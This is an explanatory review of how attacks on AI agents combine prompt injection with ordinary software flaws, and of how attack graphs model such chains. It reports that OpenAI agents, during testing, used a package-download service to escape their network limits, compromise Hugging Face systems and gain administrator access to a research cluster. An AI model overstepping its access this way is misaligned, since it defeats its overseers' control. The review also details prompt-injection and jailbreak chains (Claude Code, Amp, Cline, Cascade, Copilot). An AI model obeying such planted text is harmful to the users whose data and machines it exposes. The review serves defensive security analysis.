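Coding agents work on a developer's own machine, where they can often read passwords and keys as well as code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown sites. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, reports that one common network diagnostic command ran without approval, although it could also send data off the machine.

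An attacker could exploit CVE-2025-55284 through a code file with hidden instructions. An agent that followed them could read keys stored in the developer's private files and send them to the attacker over the public internet. The paper records no victims and does not discuss the repair.

Either remedy would have interrupted this attack. The approval gap would have done no harm by itself if the model had ignored the hidden instructions, and requiring approval for the command would have given the developer a chance to refuse it. Approval is weaker than a rule that blocks the connection, because it depends on the developer noticing something odd in a request that looks routine.

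A related flaw let Amp, another coding agent, edit its own settings file, which listed the commands that could run without approval. Planted instructions could therefore lead Amp to add the attacker's commands to the list. The usual fix is to make the file read-only for the agent.

### Cline: an incident with victims

The February 2026 compromise of Cline, an open-source coding agent, reached people who had installed it. *Clinejection* (Adnan Khan, 2026) is a first-hand account and includes Cline's emails to Khan.

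This chain started with a Claude-based agent that Cline's maintainers had set up in December 2025 to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub, which hosts Cline's code. The agent was separate from Cline itself. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, the report's title went into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands.

The job that ran this agent had limited permissions on GitHub, and the only secret it could reach directly was a key for Anthropic's service. But it shared a build cache, which stores ready-made software components, with the job that published Cline's nightly test releases. Someone who controlled the first job could put altered components into the cache, and the nightly job would then run them while holding the credentials for publishing software. Those credentials also worked for ordinary releases. On npm, a public registry from which developers install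 packages, Cline used the same package for both.

Each job looked reasonably safe when judged only by its own permissions, but the cache connected a job that read strangers' text to one that could put software on users' machines.

Khan tested the injection on a copy of the project, and the agent ran his planted code in every attempt. He reported the problem on 1 January and followed up several times without getting a substantive reply, then published on 9 February. Cline removed the bug-report agent that day, stopped using the cache in its publishing jobs, and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.

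On 17 February, someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. The altered package also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent that users had not requested. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the package was available for about eight hours and that the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads. Microsoft's researchers saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline maintains that the package delivered no malicious code and that its extensions for code editors were unaffected. The attacker could have used the same access to install password-stealing software.

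The stolen token and the unauthorised release are well established, but the role of prompt injection is less certain. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, with signs of tampering through the cache. He considered the bug-report agent the most obvious way in, but could not confirm that the intruder had used it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* likewise describes the injection as having "reportedly" happened.

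If the intruder did enter through the agent, Cline could have prevented the theft in January by stopping either the agent from running commands or the publishing jobs from using the shared cache. It had done both by 17 February, but the intruder already had the token. Fixing the flaws that exposed a credential does not disable copies of it, so only revoking the right token would have prevented the release.

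### When the software fault comes first

An attack can also begin below the model. *A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures*, a survey by Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), covers systems that combine several models with databases, other software and shared hardware. It divides attackers by their access:

- Remote users can only send requests to the system.
- Privileged software attackers have elevated control, such as an administrator's.
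- Digital hardware attackers can use or observe the machine's hardware through software, for instance by running their own programs on the same cloud server.
- Physical attackers have the machine in front of them.

The survey's main claim is that combining flaws can reduce the access an attacker needs. In its hypothetical example, a remote user's injected prompt triggers a bug in a software library, which makes the machine access certain rows of memory repeatedly. This can change bits in neighbouring rows, a hardware fault called Rowhammer, and so corrupt the numbers that make up a model. An attacker would normally need to run code on the machine to cause this.

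*Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu et al., 2026) develops the idea into a system that searches for such chains. Its main case study is about a chatbot that produces harmful content, not an agent with tools. The chatbot uses three models in sequence. The first rewrites the user's request, which tends to spoil the exact wording that a jailbreak needs. The second, a guardrail, judges whether the request is safe. The third, the generator, writes the answer.

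The attack has three stages:

1. A code-injection flaw crashes the rewriting model. The system treats rewriting as optional, so it passes the request on unchanged.
2. A memory fault changes the guardrail's copy of the request, and the guardrail judges it safe. The generator has a separate copy, which remains intact.
3. The intact request jailbreaks the generator.

The attacker does not need administrator rights or physical access, but does need to know how the system is built and to run programs on the same physical hardware as its components. The survey was meant to present attacks with weaker assumptions, but these requirements are still much more demanding than sending an email to an employee.

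Banerjee and colleagues tested the later stages separately. They tried three kinds of memory change on 50 harmful prompts, and the guardrail let through 72%, 82% or 94% of them, depending on the kind. They also produced text that jailbroke the generator for 41 prompts, a success rate that they enter in their calculation as 82%. For the chance of causing the memory fault on real hardware, they used figures of 97.3% and 99.3% from earlier papers. They then multiplied the three rates. For the most effective kind of change, with the lower hardware figure, the result was

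0.973 × 0.94 × 0.82 ≈ 0.75.

The estimates range from 57% to 77% across all the variants, but they do not measure how often the full attack works. The calculation leaves out the chance of getting onto the right hardware and the chance of crashing the rewriting model, for which the paper cites known software flaws but gives no success rate. It also assumes that success at one stage does not affect success at the next. In a separate test, the guardrail blocked only 63% of the harmful prompts that the generator had failed to refuse, so some prompts in the main test might have passed without any memory fault.

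The chain would fail if the generator resisted the jailbreak, or if the guardrail received an accurate copy of a request that it would block. Refusing to process requests while the rewriting model is down would be a particularly simple fix for the first stage. It would also reduce availability, which engineers try to preserve by making components optional.

The abstract of *Cascade* describes a second attack, in which someone alters a knowledge database so that an agent sends a user's private data to a malicious application. The body of the paper reports no experiment with this attack. It does list redirecting a model's tool calls to malicious tools as one capability of a privileged attacker, who would already control part of the system.

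One worked example uses CVE-2024-8309, a flaw in the LangChain framework that lets a remote user's prompt lead to SQL injection. The attacker puts false information into a database, and a model later retrieves and repeats it. The chain therefore includes both an attack on software through a model and an attack on a model through software. Ordinary database protections would prevent the false entry, even without a solution to prompt injection. The example supports the claim that a software flaw can create an opening for model manipulation, but it does not show an agent sending out private data.

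### Searching for chains in 20 agents

Individual cases cannot show how common such chains are in a given set of products. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looked for them systematically in 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total.

In the motivating example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a software bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step makes sense for the task, but together they run a stranger's code on the user's machine.

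ChainFuzzer first examines each tool's code for places where input can affect a risky operation, such as running a command, querying a database or fetching a web address. It then works backwards to find tools that could supply that input, either directly or through something like a shared file. Next, it looks for a request that reliably makes the agent use the tools in the right order. Finally, it runs the chain with a test input and checks whether the dangerous effect occurs.

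The search produced 2,388 candidate chains, and ChainFuzzer found a reliable request for 2,213 of them. It confirmed 365 distinct vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of those vulnerabilities (83%) required more than one tool. Testing each tool alone would have found at most the other 63.

Wu and colleagues also checked a sample of the candidate chains by hand and judged 91.5% of the sample correct. Errors in the candidate chains affect the final count less, because ChainFuzzer confirmed each vulnerability by producing its effect.

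The underlying models often refused the test inputs. Only 18.2% of the inputs triggered the effect at first, but 88.6% did after the program automatically varied them. The models' refusals had mostly hidden the flaws in the tools, so a developer who tested with a few obvious attacks could easily have concluded that the tools were safe.

The 365 vulnerabilities that Wu and colleagues count cover attacks by malicious users who direct a remote agent themselves, as well as indirect prompt injection by outsiders who plant content for it to read. ChainFuzzer also generated requests specifically to lead the agent through each chain, whereas an outsider who plants a web page depends on someone's ordinary request leading the agent there. The count therefore shows how many dangerous chains a determined tester can make these agents follow, not how likely a normal session is to follow one.

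When a vulnerability depends on several tools, blocking any necessary step stops that chain. Checking the input to the final tool is usually a better fix because it also protects against other chains that end there. The bug-patch example is harder to fix because the final tool is meant to run code and does so correctly. The developer would have to decide which code the agent may run and where that code may come from.

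### Which protections fail together

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven published attacks, including those on Claude Code and Amp, against five established security principles. Least privilege came up in Petra's case. Complete mediation means that a reference monitor, a component outside the model, checks every requested action against a policy before it happens. Tamper resistance protects the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Secure information flow restricts where data may go and what may influence a trusted part of the system. The "human weak link" principle requires designers to plan for people approving the wrong request or choosing the wrong setting.

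In the paper's table, secure information flow fails in every attack, and at least one other principle always fails with it:

| Attack | What the attacker could get the system to do | What else failed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (2024) | Put private emails into a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | Publish its files on the internet | Least privilege |
| Devin, secret leaks | Send out stored credentials | Least privilege |
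| Cursor | Reveal code secrets and cloud credentials | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Send out stored keys | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | Run a command copied from a web page | Least privilege, human weak link |
| ChatGPT Operator | Copy personal data from a logged-in site | Human weak link |
| ChatGPT memory | Send out all later conversations | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | Approve commands in its own settings | Tamper resistance |
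| DeepSeek | Run a script in the victim's browser | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | Print control codes that the terminal obeys | Complete mediation |

Deciding which principles failed in each attack takes some judgement. The paper's text also lists least privilege as a failure in the ChatGPT memory attack, and complete mediation and tamper resistance as failures in the Cursor attack. Counting these, least privilege failed in seven of the eleven attacks instead of six.

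The perfect score for information flow is also less significant because the paper counts a failure both when private data leaves the system and when an agent accepts instructions from an unknown source. Almost any successful prompt injection would meet one of these criteria. The last column is more useful to a designer because it shows a second protection that might have worked after the model failed.

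In the DeepSeek attack, a malicious text file led the model to produce a script, which the victim's browser ran. The script stole the token that kept the victim logged in, giving the attacker full access to the account. This is cross-site scripting, which web developers have long known how to prevent by making the browser display untrusted output as text. That fix would have stopped the account takeover even if the model still followed the file's instructions. Better resistance to prompt injection would also have stopped it, unless someone found another way to get a script onto the page.

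The attack on ChatGPT Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, has no easy fix. Planted text on GitHub led the agent to a site where the user was already logged in. The agent then copied personal details from the settings page and pasted them into the attacker's page. It was supposed to be able to open pages, copy text and fill in forms, so there was no coding error to remove. A defence would have to limit which information could move between which sites. In a similar attack, AI ClickFix, a web page was used to trick an agent into copying and running a command, much as a scammer might trick a person.

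These eleven attacks are useful examples but a poor statistical sample. Ten come from the blog of one researcher, Johann Rehberger, which is also listed among the paper's author affiliations. A researcher skilled at one kind of attack will find more of that kind. Researchers also tend to work on products they can test and to publish when the result is dramatic, while criminals have good reasons to publish nothing. The table therefore can't be used to estimate what share of real attacks depend on over-broad permissions.

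The same paper discusses an incident with no outside attacker. During internal training and evaluation with some model safeguards disabled, OpenAI's agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate between separate test environments and reach the wider internet. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

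The package service had much the same role as Teams in EchoLeak and Bing in SearchLeak. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct connections but allowed this service to make outside requests for them. A filter for planted instructions would not have helped, because the agents were pursuing their assigned tasks and no outsider was directing them. Limiting the service to approved packages would have closed that route to the internet, although the agents could still have looked for another.

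## Attack graphs and their use on agents

Researchers found the attacks on Copilot, Cline and the other products by searching each product for an exploitable path. Engineers can use attack graphs to try to find such attacks earlier, while they are still designing an agent, from a description of the system. An attack chain is a sequence of steps in which each step creates a condition that the next one needs. An attack graph models all the chains that follow from a stated set of facts and rules about a system. Phillips and Swiler introduced the idea for computer networks in 1998, according to *Heuristic Approach Towards Countermeasure Selection using Attack Graphs* (2019).

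Security engineers also use two simpler ways to model attacks. A kill chain lists the stages of an attack in order. An attack tree starts from one goal and branches into the ways of reaching it. Recent work applies both to agents, but each omits something that matters when an attacker combines a manipulated AI model with a software flaw.

### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues adapt the kill chain that the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. They use the word "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware, and divide an attack into seven stages:

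1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak gets the model to do what it would otherwise refuse.
3. Reconnaissance: the injected prompt has the model find out which data and tools are within reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive beyond one session, in a stored document or in the agent's long-term memory.
5. Command and control: the agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
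6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, applications or users.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data, moves money or runs code.

Reconnaissance comes after entry here, unlike in an ordinary intrusion, because the attacker uses the prompt to do it from inside. Command and control depends on persistence, but attackers can skip other stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time.

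Brodt and colleagues applied the stages to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Their abstract counts at least 21 attacks that covered four or more stages, while their introduction counts at least fifteen. Their own table of results gives 22:

| Period | Attacks | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
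| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025–2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 |

Adding up the stages listed for each incident also gives 22. The figure of 15 covers only 2025 and 2026. The figure of 21 may come from a passage that counts two five-stage attacks in 2024, while the table lists three. No attack reached six stages.

The number of attacks with four or more stages rose from none in 2023 to seven in 2024 and fifteen in the last period. Much of the later increase reflects a larger sample, since the share of attacks with that many stages rose only from 58% to 71%. Brodt and colleagues also chose prominent cases. Only one of the 36 attacks included reconnaissance, and only two included command and control.

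The number of stages also depends on how broadly one applies the labels. EchoLeak, the attack that took data from Copilot through a single email, has four stages in their analysis. The "privilege escalation" stage is Copilot automatically mixing retrieved emails with other material, and the "persistence" stage is the email staying in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it. Both labels are defensible, but neither stage is much like a jailbreak or a lasting implant. Without the "privilege escalation" label, EchoLeak would have three stages.

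A more serious problem for combined attacks is that the kill chain obscures the ordinary flaws. It does not separate EchoLeak's leaky address filter and its Teams relay from the final stage, where the data leaves. Brodt and colleagues also exclude conventional exploits, such as those that corrupt a program's memory, from their definition of promptware. A reader of the seven stages would learn that Copilot leaked data, but not which software fixes would have hindered the leak.

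A list of stages cannot show that two conditions must hold together, or that either one would be enough, but it is useful for checking whether defences cover every stage of an attack. Brodt and colleagues reviewed defences and found none aimed at reconnaissance and only three each for lateral movement and for command and control.

### Attack trees for a healthcare assistant

Attack trees can show alternative ways to reach a goal and conditions that must hold together. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) presents attack trees for a healthcare assistant that answers questions using patients' records and outside services. There is one tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and disrupting access to the system.

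Below the goal, the tree branches at OR nodes, where any one branch is enough, and AND nodes, where the attacker needs all of them. A sequential AND also fixes their order. In a small example where the goal is to leak records, the attacker must first gain control of the channel that carries prompts and then inject a prompt. The first step is an OR node, since the attacker could be a malicious user or could intercept someone else's traffic. The tree also shows each defence at the step it makes harder.

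These trees put conventional attacks and prompt attacks into one structure. For instance, a stolen session key can let an attacker inject a prompt. To estimate how easily an attacker could take each step, Nagaraja and Bahsi matched it to a published CVE of a similar kind and reused that flaw's ratings. Where no CVE matched a step specific to language models, they adapted the ratings of a comparable flaw. The CVEs therefore represent kinds of attack, not flaws that anyone has found in the assistant. An OR node gets the score of its easiest branch, and an AND node gets the score of its hardest.

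This suits the early stages of a design because, as Nagaraja and Bahsi point out, attack graphs usually depend on details such as known vulnerabilities and network access rules, which may not exist until the system is nearly finished.

People draw the branches of an attack tree, so any chain that nobody thought of will be missing. Nagaraja and Bahsi started from a systematic catalogue of threats at each boundary, which helps but doesn't guarantee that every chain is included. Each tree also has only one goal. Hijacking a user's session helps an attacker reach both of the first two goals, so it has to appear in both trees. An attack graph can include the hijacking once and connect it to everything it makes possible, and a program can then work out the consequences.

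### State graphs and attribute graphs

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes two main ways to build an attack graph. In a state graph, each node describes the condition of the whole system after the attacker exploits a flaw. In an attribute graph, each node describes one thing, such as a flaw, a condition an attack needs, or a condition it creates.

A state graph can grow much faster than an attribute graph because each added condition can double the number of possible states. If an attacker might or might not have achieved each of n separate conditions, a state graph may need a node for every combination, up to 2ⁿ in total. An attribute graph needs only n nodes, plus one for each way of getting from some conditions to another. With 20 conditions, that is up to 1,048,576 states compared with 20 attributes.

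Attribute graphs achieve this by leaving out the order of unrelated events. Analysts who build them also generally assume that an attacker never loses anything already gained. This is often reasonable, since stealing a password does not make a stolen file disappear. The assumption works less well when one step breaks something. In the *Cascade* attack on a chatbot, the attacker crashed the model that rewrote requests, and the attack depended on that model being down. An analyst can add the condition "the rewriting model is down", but a simple attribute graph will still show the model as available in every other step. Similarly, the survey *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that graphs built from logical rules cannot properly trace causes when the rules include negation, meaning conditions of the form "X is not true".

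### Facts, rules and derivation in MulVAL

MulVAL is a widely used open-source program that builds attribute graphs by logical deduction. It takes facts and rules written in Datalog, a simple logic programming language. One fact might be that the program httpd, running on the machine webServer01, has the flaw CVE-2002-0392. Other facts describe the network, its configuration and its security policies.

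A rule has the form

L₀ :- L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ

and means that L₀ is true if all of L₁ to Lₙ are true. For example, a user can have a certain kind of access to a file if the user owns the file and the file's owner has that kind of access. The names in a rule can be variables, so this one rule covers every user, file and machine in the system.

MulVAL applies the rules to the facts, adds the resulting conclusions, and repeats until it derives nothing new. Rules can build on earlier conclusions. For example, a rule about reaching the database from the web server can use the conclusion that an attacker can run code on the web server. The resulting graph has nodes for facts, uses of rules, and derived goals. A rule node requires all the nodes that lead into it, while a goal requires only one of the rules that lead to it. An engineer can start at any goal and trace back to the exact facts and rules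 behind it, as *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) describes.

MulVAL is also fast, because it produces one compact graph that contains all the attack paths. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) contrasts MulVAL's polynomial running time with the exponential time that some other tools need to list every path. *Attack Graph Obfuscation* (2019) reports that MulVAL can handle networks of thousands of machines. Listing the paths in the graph one at a time can still take exponentially long. For example, if an attack has ten steps and two ways of doing each, the graph needs about twenty rule nodes but contains 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different paths.

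The graph contains everything that follows from the input, and nothing else. If an analyst leaves out a flaw or a rule, MulVAL produces a smaller graph with no sign that anything is missing. An empty attack graph may mean that the system is safe, or that its owners have not described it fully.

### How ATAG describes agents

MulVAL's original rules deal with machines, accounts and networks. Gandhi and colleagues extended it to systems of several agents in which each agent runs on a language model. Their framework, ATAG, adds new kinds of fact:

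| Kind of fact | What it records |
|---|---|
| Input and output agents | Which agents take the user's request, and which give the final answer or action |
| Tools | Which tools each agent has |
| Direct links | Which agent passes data to which, and by what channel |
| Indirect flows | Data that agents exchange through shared storage |
| Outside contact | Which agents exchange data with the internet, and through what service |
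| Models | Which language model each agent runs on |
| Model weaknesses | Attacks known to work on a given model, and what they harm |
| Missing safeguards | Protections that an agent lacks, such as input sanitization |

Recording a safeguard as missing avoids the trouble with negation, because "input sanitization is missing" is a positive statement. However, if an analyst forgets to record that an agent has no input sanitization, every rule that needs this fact will fail, and the agent will look protected. The fact also cannot represent partial protection, although real filters for planted instructions catch some attacks and miss others.

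ATAG needs a list of language model weaknesses, similar to the CVE list for software. Gandhi and colleagues found no standard list, so they started one, the LLM vulnerability database. When they published, it had 44 records on 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and from attacks they carried out themselves. Each record combines an attack procedure, a model version and a technique, and may also give the kinds of tools involved, the severity and the reported attack success rate. In one record, an attacker plants a single malicious file among the documents that a version of Meta's Llama 3 model consults, with a reported success rate of 64%.

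With 44 records for 37 versions, most versions can have only one or two known weaknesses. The actual number is surely higher, because the database includes only what someone has tested and written up. Each record is also tied to an exact version, so when a developer switches to a new model, the weaknesses disappear from the graph until somebody tests the new model, even if it fails in the same way as the old one.

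### The trip planner

Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on two applications. The first plans holidays using three agents in sequence. A city selection agent works out where and when the user wants to go, a travel research agent gathers information from the web, and an itinerary agent writes the final plan.

In the staged attack, someone adds a line to the user's request telling the system to favour a certain travel blog. The first agent passes this on. The second visits the blog, where hidden text recommends a place of the attacker's choosing as an excellent restaurant. The third adds the place to the itinerary, sending the traveller somewhere that could be dangerous.

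ATAG derives this attack in three steps, each from one rule:

| Agent | Facts the rule needs | Earlier goal it needs | Goal it derives |
|---|---|---|---|
| City selection | It takes the user's request; it runs on GPT-4o-mini; that model has a weakness to injected links; input sanitization is missing | None | City selection is vulnerable to prompt injection |
| Travel research | City selection passes data to it; it runs on GPT-4o-mini; that model has a weakness to malicious outside contact; it uses the internet | Prompt injection at city selection | Travel research is vulnerable to excessive agency, meaning that it does more than its task requires |
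| Itinerary | Travel research passes data to it; it runs on GPT-4o-mini; that model has a weakness to malicious retrieved content; it gives the final answer | Excessive agency at travel research | The itinerary agent is vulnerable to misinformation |

The complete graph has twelve fact nodes, three rule nodes and three goals. Because there is only one path, removing any of the twelve facts removes the final goal. Adding input sanitization to the first agent would remove the whole graph, while cutting the third agent's link to the second would leave the first two goals in place. Even in this small case, the graph, unlike a description of the attack, gives an engineer a list of the conditions the attack depends on, each a possible place to stop it.

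All three weaknesses in the graph are in GPT-4o-mini, not in the code that reads web pages or passes data between agents.

### The email responder

The second application answers email. An orchestrator gives work to four other agents, which fetch messages, sort them into categories, rank them by urgency, and draft and send replies.

Gandhi and colleagues attacked the email system with two emails. The first pressured the categorizer to reveal its instructions, which the drafter then sent back in a reply, showing the attacker how the system worked. The second presented a search for confidential messages as an urgent task. The drafter ran the search and replied with the senders, subjects and opening words of the messages it found. ATAG's graph runs from prompt injection at the orchestrator, through the fetcher and the categorizer, to two harmful results at the drafter, the leaks of the instructions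 and of the user's data.

This graph contains no CVE either. Its vulnerability facts are four weaknesses of GPT-4o-mini. ATAG has a type of fact for tools, but neither published set of facts uses it, and no published rule does. An SQL injection flaw in a database tool would therefore have no effect on the graph.

MulVAL could handle such a flaw, since it was built to analyze CVEs, but ATAG's new rules cover only weaknesses in language models. To connect the two, someone would have to write rules for how a manipulated model can reach a software flaw, and for what an attacker who exploits that flaw can then do to a model.

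### Rules that follow a known story

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that ATAG captured all the attacks they demonstrated, which shows that the language of facts and rules can describe such attacks. The result does not show that ATAG can find previously unknown attacks, because the same people staged the attacks and wrote rules to match them.

Some of the rules are too specific to these attacks to be much use elsewhere. The rule for leaking data requires the drafter to be vulnerable to leaking instructions first. In the staged attack, the first leak helped the attacker plan the second, but an attacker who guessed how the system worked could send the second email straight away. If a developer stopped the agents from revealing their instructions, the data leak would disappear from the graph, even though the email that causes it might still work.

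Both graphs also begin with an agent that takes the user's request. In the email attack, the user asked only for help with the day's messages, and the hostile text came from an outsider's email. If the developer added input sanitization to the orchestrator, ATAG would derive no attack, which would be correct only if the sanitization also covered incoming mail. Likewise, the travel research agent could come across a poisoned web page while working on an innocent request. Indirect prompt injection usually starts this way, but the rules for the trip planner cannot derive such an attack.

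The rules also depend on how the agents are arranged. Suppose a developer adds a fourth agent to the trip planner, between city selection and travel research, to tidy up the user's request. The attacker's line could easily pass through this agent, but ATAG's second rule requires a direct link from the agent that takes the request to the agent that uses the internet. The rule would no longer apply, and the graph would stop after the first goal.

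The published facts for the email responder have a smaller problem. ATAG's rules for the categorizer require facts stating which model it runs on and that it lacks input sanitization, but the list includes neither. The list states twice that the drafter lacks input sanitization, so one of those lines was perhaps meant for the categorizer. It also spells one weakness differently from the rule that uses it. These are probably slips in preparing the lists for print. But a logic program matches names exactly, and such slips in a real analysis would remove the attack from the graph without warning.

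Every agent in both applications runs on the same model, so the cases also don't show how well ATAG handles agents that run on different models. A developer might want to know whether replacing the model in one agent would break an attack chain. They could in principle use the graphs to find out, but only if the database had good records for both models.

A fair test of prediction would fix the rules in advance, apply them to applications the rule writers had never seen, and then try the attack chains the program derived. It would also count the working attacks the program missed. General rules are the most likely to do well on such a test. MulVAL's rule about file access applies to any user and any file, so it can combine with other rules in ways its author never considered. A rule that text can influence any agent that reads it, directly or through other agents, could do the same.

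Writing rules takes expert effort, so researchers have tried to automate it. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) turns written reports about attacks into Datalog-style rules with conditions and results. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) uses language models to write rules for MulVAL, then gives the resulting graphs to an agent that tests systems for flaws. Either approach could supply more rules about agents. However, a rule taken from a report describes a step that someone has already used, so any discoveries would have to come from combining steps in new ways.

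### A graph with both kinds of flaw

Petra's mail assistant makes a convenient example of what a mixed graph would contain. Take these facts about it:

1. Anyone can send Petra an email.
2. The assistant reads her mailbox.
3. Its model sometimes follows instructions planted in what it reads.
4. The assistant can use the web tool.
5. The web tool accepts internal addresses.
6. An internal page shows staff records without asking for a password.
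7. The web tool can also send requests to outside addresses.

Three rules are enough to connect these facts. Facts 1, 2 and 3 together imply that a stranger can steer the assistant. Adding facts 4, 5 and 6 implies that the stranger can make it read the internal page. Adding fact 7 implies that the stranger can receive the page's contents, because the assistant can put them into a request to an outside address.

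Fact 3 is a model-level weakness, fact 5 is an ordinary software flaw, and fact 7 is how a web tool normally works. The final goal depends on all three.

The graph also helps engineers judge a repair. Blocking internal addresses removes fact 5, so the last two goals can no longer be derived. But the first goal remains, so the stranger can still steer an assistant that reads Petra's mail and can contact outside addresses. With one more rule, the theft of her mail would follow from these facts, without any software flaw. An engineer who looked only at the original chain might think the repair had solved the problem.

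Several researchers have drawn graphs that combine AI weaknesses with software flaws. In Dehghantanha's causal graph, each arrow is labelled with the attacker's technique and the condition it needs, and marks show where a defence could cut the path. The graph illustrates example scenarios and is not the output of a program. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025) models an agent with five nodes for input, configuration, execution, output and response. In one of its combined attacks, an injected prompt leads the system to stop validating its input, so malformed data can exploit a conventional flaw. Its chained attacks pass through the five nodes in a fixed order, so the model is closer to a kill chain than to MulVAL's graphs.

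### Testing the paths in AgentLens

*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to building a mixed graph automatically from a real agent. Its program reads an agent's source code and configuration. It makes a node for each relevant component, such as a tool, a memory store or the code that calls the model, and connects components that call each other, exchange data or control each other's operation.

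AgentLens then marks components that may have weaknesses. It draws possible weaknesses from public vulnerability databases, including reports about similar parts of other agents, and from a scan of the code by Claude Code. It also records the agent's protections, such as input checks and requests for human approval. In the coding agent Aider, for example, one model plans a change and a second model carries it out. AgentLens marks the handoff between them as weak because the code there switches off a check on the first model's output.

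Next, AgentLens looks for paths that untrusted content could take from its entry point to an operation that could do damage, such as running a command or writing a file. It removes duplicates and tests every remaining path on the running agent with its normal protections in place. Security experts review the findings.

Lv and colleagues ran it on five widely used coding agents:

| Agent | Components marked as weak | Paths | Weak components per path, on average | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
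|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 2.53 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 1.00 | 6 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 3.83 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 1.06 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 1.82 | 10 |

In total, 70 paths led to 44 confirmed vulnerabilities, at an average of about 40 minutes of computing time per agent. The number of suspected weaknesses was a poor guide to the number of real ones. MetaGPT had more than twice as many suspected weaknesses as Roo-Code but fewer confirmed vulnerabilities. The graph is meant to find routes from an attacker to something harmful, and many weak components were not on any such route.

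The averages also show that many paths did not combine weaknesses. In MetaGPT and Cline, almost every path contained just one weak component, though the path may have passed through several sound ones. The paths in Goose and Aider are better examples of combined weaknesses. Lv and colleagues do not report how many of the 44 vulnerabilities needed more than one weakness.

Twelve of the vulnerabilities have received CVE identifiers, and these cover both kinds of flaw. One in Aider closely resembles the problem with Petra's assistant. Text in a project's documentation, together with the task, could lead the agent to request an internal address that outsiders should not be able to reach. One in Roo-Code involves a sign-in code sent over an unencrypted connection, with no planted text. Six of the twelve are officially categorized as code injection, but at least four of those six concern instructions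 planted in project files, code comments or a tool's response. An engineer who searched the CVE list for prompt injection by category could miss them.

AgentLens provides better evidence of prediction than ATAG does. Lv and colleagues excluded existing vulnerability reports about the agent versions they tested, so the program could not look up the answers. They also tested it on 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, the agent that the attacker installed in the Cline incident. It found 15 of them and made no false reports. The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, might have seen some of these vulnerabilities in its training data, but when Lv and colleagues ran it three times without the rest of AgentLens, it found none in one run and two in each of the others.

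Other tools did worse on the same agents. In Langflow, a program for building agents, AgentLens found 11 vulnerabilities, while AgentFuzz, which tests agents with single prompts, found three. Agent Audit, which only reads the code, found no real vulnerabilities, and its false alarms included dummy passwords in test files. Both comparisons suggest that it helps to trace a path through several steps and then test it.

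The tests matter because a path in AgentLens proves much less than a derivation in MulVAL. The path is a sequence of connected components, and the connections do not establish that an attack will work. MulVAL's rules can also express a condition that depends on two separate branches, which a single path does not naturally do. AgentLens uses a language model to work out how a path's weaknesses and protections interact, and to write a realistic test. A successful test is strong evidence of a flaw, but a test may fail only because the model wrote it poorly or because the attack needed more than the five turns of conversation that Lv and colleagues allowed. AgentLens missed five vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, so a clean result does not show that an agent is safe.

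Some of the confirmed cases also start with the user's own request. In MetaGPT, a user could ask for files outside the folder the agent was supposed to stay in. This matters much more when strangers share an agent on a company's server than when the agent runs on the user's own laptop.

### Reconstructing an attack afterwards

Graphs can also help establish what happened after an incident has occurred. In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a two-layer graph for this purpose from the records of a running agent. One layer contains lasting parts of the system, such as models, tools and stored memories. The other contains events from a particular run, including what the agent read, the reasons it gave and the actions it took.

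Li and colleagues use the example of a deleted file to explain why an ordinary log is not enough. The log entry may look the same whether the user asked for the deletion or a poisoned document led the agent to do it. With their graph, an investigator can trace back from the deletion to the text that influenced it, then trace forward to see what else that text affected. A permission check lacks this information about what influenced an action when the agent is a confused deputy.

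The researchers tested the method on OpenClaw with four staged attacks, and the graph reconstructed all four. In one, text planted in the agent's memory during one session caused harm in a later session. As with ATAG, the researchers knew the attacks in advance, but this matters less here because an investigator also starts with a known harm. A bigger problem is that the graph relies partly on the agent's recorded reasoning. If that reasoning omits the text that influenced the model, the graph may not trace the harm all the way back to the attacker.

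## Why parts that are safe alone can be unsafe together

Most of the seven facts in the mixed graph of Petra's mail assistant are harmless on their own, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time could approve nearly all of them. Together, they let a stranger read the company's staff records.

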